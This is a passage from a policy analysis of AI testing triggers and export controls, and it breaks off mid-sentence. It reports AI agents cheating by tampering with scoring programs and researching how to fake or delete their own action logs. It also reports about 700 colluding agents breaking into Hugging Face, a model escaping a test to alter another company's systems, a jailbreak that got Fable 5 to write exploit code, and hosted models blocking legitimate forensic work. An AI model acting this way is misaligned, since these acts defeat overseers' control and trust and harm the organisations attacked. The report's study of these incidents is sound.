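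Distillation may also link origin to risk. In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

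The accusation concerns how the companies acquired their models' abilities and includes no comparison of safeguards. Distillation could plausibly weaken safeguards, because a developer can keep the stronger model's useful answers and throw away its refusals, but a developer in any country could do that. If the agencies are right, some of the dangerous ability in Chinese models also came from American models, which is a reason to look at what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

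The differences among Chinese developers are the main evidence against the idea that origin causes the weaknesses. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack in 2025, while Zhipu's resisted every public attack in 2026, though both companies were subject to the same laws and government.

### Local copies and derivatives

Some of the weaknesses that CAISI found remain when the models run on American servers. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Zhipu and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. It warned that tests of the companies' hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. So a company can't avoid these weaknesses merely by keeping its data away from Beijing, but it can add its own filters to a downloaded model.

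Little is known about the effect of further training, because CAISI's five reports cover no derivatives. Cursor's extra training could have made Composer 2 easier or harder to hijack than Kimi K2.5, or made no difference. Rio 3.5 Open is a similar case. An origin trigger that follows the weights rests on the assumption that derivatives inherit the weaknesses of a Chinese base model, and no published government test supports this for either of the two derivatives among the test cases.

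### Cheating and break-ins by American models

The claim that models made elsewhere don't share these weaknesses is the easiest to check, and it is false. One measure is how often an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker runs each agent through 25 scenarios, five times for each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

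| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, US | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google, US | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, US | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Include Zhipu, Moonshot and Nvidia | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, US | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google, US | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that open models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot and the American chip company Nvidia were among the least honest. But the two least honest models were closed and American, and scores varied more among Google's models than among all open-weight models. A rule that exempted American developers would exempt both the most honest agent and the least honest one. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to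 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), but far too small to close a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating did cheat. It gave closed American models 475 runs each on cyber tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on the model's ability.

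Some American models went further and attacked real organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack.

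The agents were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They also researched ways to fake or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. METR's account is unusually good evidence about an incident inside a company, although METR depended on OpenAI for its data and accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave it fuller records after it complained of gaps.

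A few weeks later, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI's tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker says the same evaluation exposed a growing problem of control.

These break-ins show a gap in coverage, since a trigger aimed at China would have required no test of any of the models involved. They don't establish that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones. American developers have the most capable models, and evaluators have tested those models more closely for this kind of behaviour. UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, according to Just Security, while the US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese ones,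 so each institute has found problems mainly in the models it examined. A Chinese model might well have done the same in the same tests, as the reports of Kimi K3's escape suggest.

Company-level ratings support the same conclusion. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". American companies also received the top grades. In *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, Hansen (2025) pointed out that CAISI's 2025 comparison left out xAI's Grok. The comparison's American average therefore came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that did best in Gray Swan's cheating test.

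### Country, format, money and age

Most of these comparisons are between closed American models and open Chinese ones, so they can't separate the effect of country from the effect of release format. The data fit both CAISI's description of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as Chinese models that trail American ones and UK AISI's analysis of them as open models that trail closed ones.

Gray Swan tested how often attackers could hijack agents with hidden instructions, and 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports the results across 15 attacks. Attackers hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American open-weight model, in 94.3% of cases and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese one, in 64.7%. For the best closed American models, two versions of Gemini 4, the rates were 2.3% and 2.5%. This suggests that whether a model's weights are open matters more than its country of origin. However, the comparison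 includes only one open-weight model from each country, and GLM-5.2's good results show that an open model can resist at least the publicly known attacks.

CAISI's older figures are also less clear-cut when the American model is open-weight. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on one cyber benchmark (50.5% to 42.2%) and lower on another (40% to 49.5%).

None of these tests controls for spending on safety, so its effect is harder to examine. According to CAISI, Zhipu's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which must limit what it can spend on filters and on paying people to attack its models. If money explains the problems, a small American developer should have similar ones, and a Chinese company that became rich might not.

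A model's age also affects its risk. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI frequently got an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to follow malicious instructions. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A Chinese model that is eight months behind in ability may simply be behind in security too, with the same weaknesses American models had the previous year.

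A better comparison has been possible since October 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. CAISI could test it alongside a Chinese open-weight model of similar age and ability, first without filters and then with the same filters on both. The release format couldn't explain any remaining difference, though Meta's much larger budget still could.

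## Nationality rules in export controls

An origin trigger depends on who made a model, while export controls depend mainly on who receives it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two related American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The order is the most direct test so far of how a nationality rule works on a hosted model.

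### How the rules reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of technology and other items. The Commerce Department exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditing office, the department keeps a list of controlled items. The department can require a licence before anyone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country.

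Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the United States is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second is called a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's country. An American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its California office has exported the design to China. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the relevant country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An engineer who left China and became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

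Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when either is exchanged in speech or writing. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations stop applying to most technology and software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Downloadable weights fit that description unless their licence limits redistribution.

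BIS normally writes rules for everyone, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter is private and takes effect at once, with no public comment period. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls

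Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had approved the release.

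Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, later said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

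On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds:

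1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

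The second ground concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies. Mayer Brown calls that combination unprecedented.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The rule was meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreign intelligence services, but the shutdown interrupted an allied government's safety tests. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models.

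The next day Z.ai (Zhipu) released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro published its Qwen-based model a day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both releases as responses to the ban. Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day, so the ban can have affected only when Z.ai released it and how Z.ai advertised it. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 far weaker at building exploits than Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, so it didn't replace what the department had restricted. But foreign companies that had just lost an American supplier could download and keep it.

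Domestic opposition grew quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had skipped a required consultation between agencies, and whether it had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

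Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sought an injunction and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, the foreign nationals they employ, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved institutions at more than 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Fable 5 stayed under export control, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That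 order makes more sense for a rule about who receives a model than for one that ranks models by danger. Officials could vet the approved institutions, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, which left Legion with no order for a court to block. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to secure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

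### Why the government acted, and how strong its reasons were

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Since Fable is the same underlying model, only its safeguards keep the public from using that ability. If someone had found a jailbreak that removed them generally, a foreign intelligence service could have used it through an ordinary account. The department had to decide before it knew how broadly the Amazon technique worked. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical question afterwards.

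That is a reasonable way to treat a closed model, because its developer can switch it back on. The department also had few alternatives, since the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary programme and no federal statute let officials require a test or a pause. The controls led Anthropic to improve its safeguards and offer the government earlier access to future models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary programme, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers find it harder to refuse voluntary testing when the agency can restrict their main product.

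The evidence for this order looks much weaker. Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. All eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the department hadn't publicly explained its concern by the time Legion sued. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it followed an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

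If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order kept foreigners from getting something from Fable that they could already get by downloading a Chinese model. The stronger argument for the order is that the jailbreak might have led to worse ones. That risk would make it defensible to suspend access briefly while the two sides examined the jailbreak, but a ban on every foreigner needed more support than the department has made public.

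The procedure was also minimal. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Under an ordinary testing statute, the company would at least have known which test its model had failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

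### Whether remote access is an export

The law on physical copies of a model is fairly clear, because weights are technology or something very like it, and sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign employee fits the existing definitions. But Fable's users never received its weights; they sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and got text back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and any use of the model at all. Only the last would justify the order as written.

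The department's own record counts against that reading. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 BIS wrote that the mere possibility of access to technology isn't a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

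Harvard Law Review considers the department's best available reply, which is that access can lead to possession. A company with enough accounts can distil the model, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with Fable one.

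A second argument is that the model's answers are themselves the export. The statute's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory could support a ban on particular answers, but it would support a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was disputed.

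The exclusion for published information makes the department's position harder to defend. If using Fable releases its technology, then Anthropic had been releasing it to almost anyone who signed up, and the exclusion covers subscriptions open to any buyer. The department could reply that subscribers never get a copy they can pass on, but that comes close to conceding that they never received the technology.

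On balance, the critics read the current regulations more accurately, though Rozenshtein thought the order was at least plausible when it came out. The question matters less for policy than for the Fable case, because Congress can change the answer by passing the Remote Access Security Act. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) raises the harder problem that controls on access require companies to monitor their users and judge their intentions, a job that export law did not originally give to software suppliers.

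### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time and added new controls on chips. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, estimated that this threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was covered.

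The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its training exceeded the limit, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. This makes sense for an export rule, because there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. But the controls would have loosened every time a Chinese or American company published a stronger model. The Fable order had no such provision, though a similar comparison would have been useful because the dispute was about whether weaker models could do the same thing.

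Derivatives got a formula. With $B$ again as the base model's computation and $A$ as the new developer's addition, a closed derivative of an open-weight model came under the rule if

$$A > \max\left(2.5 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25\,(A+B)\right)$$

The two limits, 25% of the total computation and $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, are equal when the total is $10^{26}$, the rule's main threshold. Above that total, the 25% share is the higher limit. In the same month, BIS refused to set a minimum share for Chinese code in connected cars, so it evidently thought that shares made sense for training. Composer 2 would easily meet the 25% condition, since Cursor attributes about three-quarters of the computation to its own work. It would come under the rule only if that work also exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, regardless of its base model's Chinese nationality.

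A recipient's nationality depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A company could receive controlled weights without a licence if that headquarters was in the United States or one of 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and if the company stored the weights securely outside the countries under American arms embargoes. BIS would normally refuse licences for other recipients. A British company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore receive the weights without a licence, but a Singaporean company's subsidiary in Britain would need one and would probably be refused. The test takes account of who controls the recipient, but not of what the recipient plans to do with the weights.

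The rule dealt with staff far better than the Fable order did, because it exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or the allied countries. Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to their own models in June 2026 until Lutnick exempted them. Under the rule, they would have kept that access.

The rule also covered closed weights produced in other countries if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to American export law. A foreign developer could avoid the rule by publishing the weights. The rule might have covered Kimi K3's weights during the eleven days when the model was available only online, depending on the chips and the amount of computation used to train it. Once Moonshot published the weights, they would have been exempt.

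BIS never enforced the rule, so there is evidence of how its drafters tried to solve the problems but not of how well it would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Many accounts, including Rozenshtein's and the Harvard Law Review's, describe the rule as rescinded, but GAO found in May 2026 that the Commerce Department hadn't completed the rescission procedure and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

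### China's draft list

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Before June, American companies thought US controls also excluded this kind of remote access.

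The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides simplified licensing for open-source exports. K3's published weights would be exempt. A future Moonshot model might still need a licence before publication if it used a listed technology, which would give Chinese officials a chance to stop a release. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

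| | Fable and Mythos order | AI Diffusion Rule | China's draft list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models | Closed weights above a compute threshold | 23 AI technologies |
| Use through a server | Covered for all foreign persons | Not covered | Not covered |
| Published weights | Not at issue; both models are closed | Exempt | Exempt if already public; simpler licences for new releases |
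| Position in December 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Unenforced since May 2025 | Draft, with advance registration |

### What carries over to a testing trigger

A testing rule has to apply before a model has users, so it can't depend on the users' nationality. In the Fable case, the department picked the models because of what it feared they could do, then used nationality to determine who would lose access. A testing law could use nationality the same way after a model failed. An agency might let trusted partners use the model while the developer repaired its safeguards, as Lutnick did with Mythos.

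Nationality is a poor guide to danger, even when a rule uses it only to decide who loses access. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal with the Amazon jailbreak could have kept using Fable, while Legion's Canadian programmers would have lost access. The government's worry about foreign military intelligence was legitimate, but a foreign intelligence service could also recruit an American or steal an American's account. In practice, the difficulty was checking nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A company could break the rule just by running a customer service chatbot.

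Most of this harm fell on American companies. Anthropic lost its main new product for 18 days, and its customers had to find substitutes. Z.ai, which was already on the Entity List, could still publish GLM-5.2 worldwide the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at leading American laboratories, because up to 70% of the technical staff there are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. But the order could still have locked out people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

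A testing law could avoid part of this problem by setting public criteria that apply to every developer that sells in the United States. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar within export law by listing the technical features that worry it in its temporary category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance what the government considered dangerous, and the control would depend on the model's properties instead of on who received the letter.

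Publishing the weights defeats nearly all of these controls, and both governments have exemptions that reflect this. American export controls exclude published information, with a narrow exception for certain computer files for making firearms that someone posts online ready for use in a machine tool. BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous weights. This would give it a legal basis for stopping an American developer such as Meta before it published a model, but wouldn't stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

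## Open or closed release as the trigger

A release-format trigger can exempt open-weight models from testing or make them pass a stricter test than closed models. In August 2026 the White House reportedly left open models out of its voluntary testing programme. In December the Chinese developer DeepSeek went the other way, adopting a policy that makes it harder to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model online.

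### Releases between open and closed

Several kinds of release fall between a file that anyone can download and a service that runs only on the developer's servers.

| Kind of release | Who can get the weights | Can the developer withdraw the model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer and its hosting partners | Yes | Claude Fable 5 |
| Closed product built on an open model | Anyone, but only for the base model | The product, but not the base model | Composer 2 |
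| Gated download | People the developer has approved | Only if every recipient cooperates | None of the five test cases |
| Download under a restrictive licence | Anyone | No, though it can sue people who break the licence | Kimi K3 |
| Online launch with the weights later | At first nobody outside, then anyone | Only until it publishes the weights | Muse Spark 1.2 |

The best place to draw the line between open and closed models depends on whether the rule exempts open models or requires them to be tested. If open models are exempt, developers will want theirs to count as open, and a company could skip the test at its online launch by promising to publish the weights later. Meta planned from the start to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but the model stayed closed for ten weeks. An exemption should therefore begin only when anyone can download the weights.

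If open models face a stricter test, developers will want theirs to count as closed, and they could easily claim this by limiting downloads to approved users. But any one of those users could make the model public by posting a copy. The stricter test should cover any release that gives outsiders the weights, except releases to hosting partners that have agreed to keep them secure.

A definition of open release based on licence terms, like the one in the EU's exemption for open-source models, might not count Kimi K3 as open, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. For testing purposes, K3 is clearly open, because a criminal can download it and ignore the licence.

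### The White House framework of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, administration officials met AI companies to go through the framework that the June executive order had called for, on reviewing advanced models before release. The White House didn't publish it, so the public knows its contents only from people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

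Developers submit such models voluntarily, and the government has 30 days to review them. During that time, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The developer's staff would have limited access. Nolan (2026) notes this provision in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* because earlier proposals have overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models.

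The Wall Street Journal gave a narrower definition in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), reporting that the framework covers only closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. Ramkumar's sources expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

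Press accounts also differ on which open models are exempt. Ramkumar described an exemption for American companies' open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the same version, apparently second-hand. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models, without mentioning nationality. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) likewise described the exempt models as open, and also as lower-cost.

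This disagreement doesn't currently affect who gets reviewed. If only closed American models are covered, as Ramkumar reported, Chinese open models are outside the framework whether or not the exemption mentions them. The disagreement would matter if Congress made the framework mandatory and extended it to foreign developers. Exempting all open models would then excuse both Kimi K3 and the downloadable Muse Spark from review, while exempting only American open models would excuse just Muse Spark and so make the trigger depend on origin.

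The administration seems to have other plans for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it relies on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. The administration had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement in October 2026, and that it is unclear how the order treats models that others have trained further. These measures limit purchases and use but don't require testing.

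The exemption may not last. The day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. Xinhua reported that an exempt model might still face review if it made a breakthrough in capability. It is unclear whether the administration has since changed the exemption. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its text.

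### The argument for an exemption

Two industry letters from July 2026 made the case for openness, though they were mainly responding to a proposal to restrict Chinese open models. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first on 22 July. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products, and warned that cutting off foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence" for American startups. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed the second two days later. They argued that open-weight models strengthen competition and that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

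The signatories have money at stake. Y Combinator owns shares in startups that can build more cheaply on free models. Nvidia makes open models and sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Dell sells servers. JP Schnapper-Casteras, who quotes both letters in his Atlantic Council article, is general counsel of a venture capital firm with AI investments. According to Mitchell, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before officials presented the framework. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association.

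The letters' argument about competition is much weaker against a test than against a ban. A startup that has to wait a month for a new open model can keep using the old one, and it loses the new one only if that model fails the test. The wait would still be a burden for small developers, especially if a government tester had a long queue.

An exemption could hurt the developers it is meant to help. Some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights also didn't know whether they were allowed to submit a model. Letting them volunteer for the test would solve that problem.

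Openness also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but those models blocked the work. According to the Atlantic Council article, it did its forensic analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. This shows the harm that overcautious filters can do and is a good reason to have capable open models available. It's a weaker reason to leave them untested, because a model that passed a month-long review would have been just as useful afterwards.

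A third argument is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. This applies to tests of safeguards but not to tests of ability. If an open model refuses every request for malware in a test, testers can infer little about a copy whose refusals someone has removed. But Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small simulated network in tests, and removing its refusals won't make it less able to do so.

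MacCarthy replies that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because someone may remove them. That is reasonable, because many users will never modify the model. His comparison with closed models is less convincing, because a closed model's developer can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access.

### The argument for equal treatment

The argument for treating open and closed models equally is that publishing a model doesn't make it safer. MacCarthy uses Meta's models to show how odd it is to exempt open ones. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because Irregular, the company running the test, had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed the break-in on 5 August, the day it launched Muse Spark 1.2. Under a rule that exempts open models, Meta could have avoided a review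 of the newer model by publishing its weights at launch.

The exemption also encourages developers to release models openly, which they can't undo. A company with a closed model that might fail the test can avoid it by giving the model away. Anthropic is unlikely to do this, because it makes its money by selling access. Nvidia would lose much less, since people who download its models still need chips. Evading the rule would therefore cost companies that sell access to models much more than companies that sell something else.

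MacCarthy also argues that the United States would give up diplomatic leverage with China by exempting open models. If it required every model to pass a safety review before entering its market, it would have something to offer in negotiations.

MacCarthy is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University and doesn't write on behalf of a developer, but his proposal would benefit companies with closed models. Anthropic, for example, would gain if its competitors' downloadable models had to wait for the same review.

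Equal treatment of open and closed models is hard to define. CAISI's comparison of safeguards included the effect of the filters that developers apply to closed models. Switching those filters off would test both kinds of model under the same conditions, but it would overstate the danger of closed models in the hands of ordinary users. A law that applies the same trigger to both might still have to specify different tests.

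### The argument for a stricter test

Open models should face stricter tests if flaws that testers miss in them can be abused for longer. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. If the company had published the weights and people had used them for a year, the same flaw could have been abused for about 120 times as long. Assuming equal harm per day, testers would have to cut the chance of missing such a flaw by a factor of about 120 to keep the expected harm the same.

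The harm from a published model should decline as defenders fix the software flaws it can exploit, but its daily harm could be higher from the start than a closed model's because nobody monitors how people use their copies. Both effects are hard to estimate, but an error that nobody can reverse still justifies more caution than one the developer can correct quickly.

Opponents of a stricter test for open models can point out that most of the serious incidents so far involved closed models, as MacCarthy acknowledges. Such a test would also favour companies that sell closed models, because their free competitors would reach the market later. Researchers would also have to wait longer to inspect the weights, and allowing that inspection is one of the main safety benefits of publishing them.

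A staged release reduces these drawbacks. The developer first offers the model online, as Moonshot and Meta did, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. This gives outsiders time to look for flaws while the developer can still respond. But online use mostly shows how the model behaves with filters and monitoring in place, so testers still need to examine the model without them before the developer publishes the weights.

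### DeepSeek's test of added risk

DeepSeek once said that it released all its model weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them almost without restriction. Its new policy, published on 3 December 2026, keeps the commitment to open weights but attaches conditions. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company now assesses online service and open-weight release separately, and that permission for one doesn't carry over to the other.

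The central idea is to measure how much risk a new model would add to what people can already get. If a more dangerous model is already available for download, withholding a weaker one achieves little. The policy works roughly as follows:

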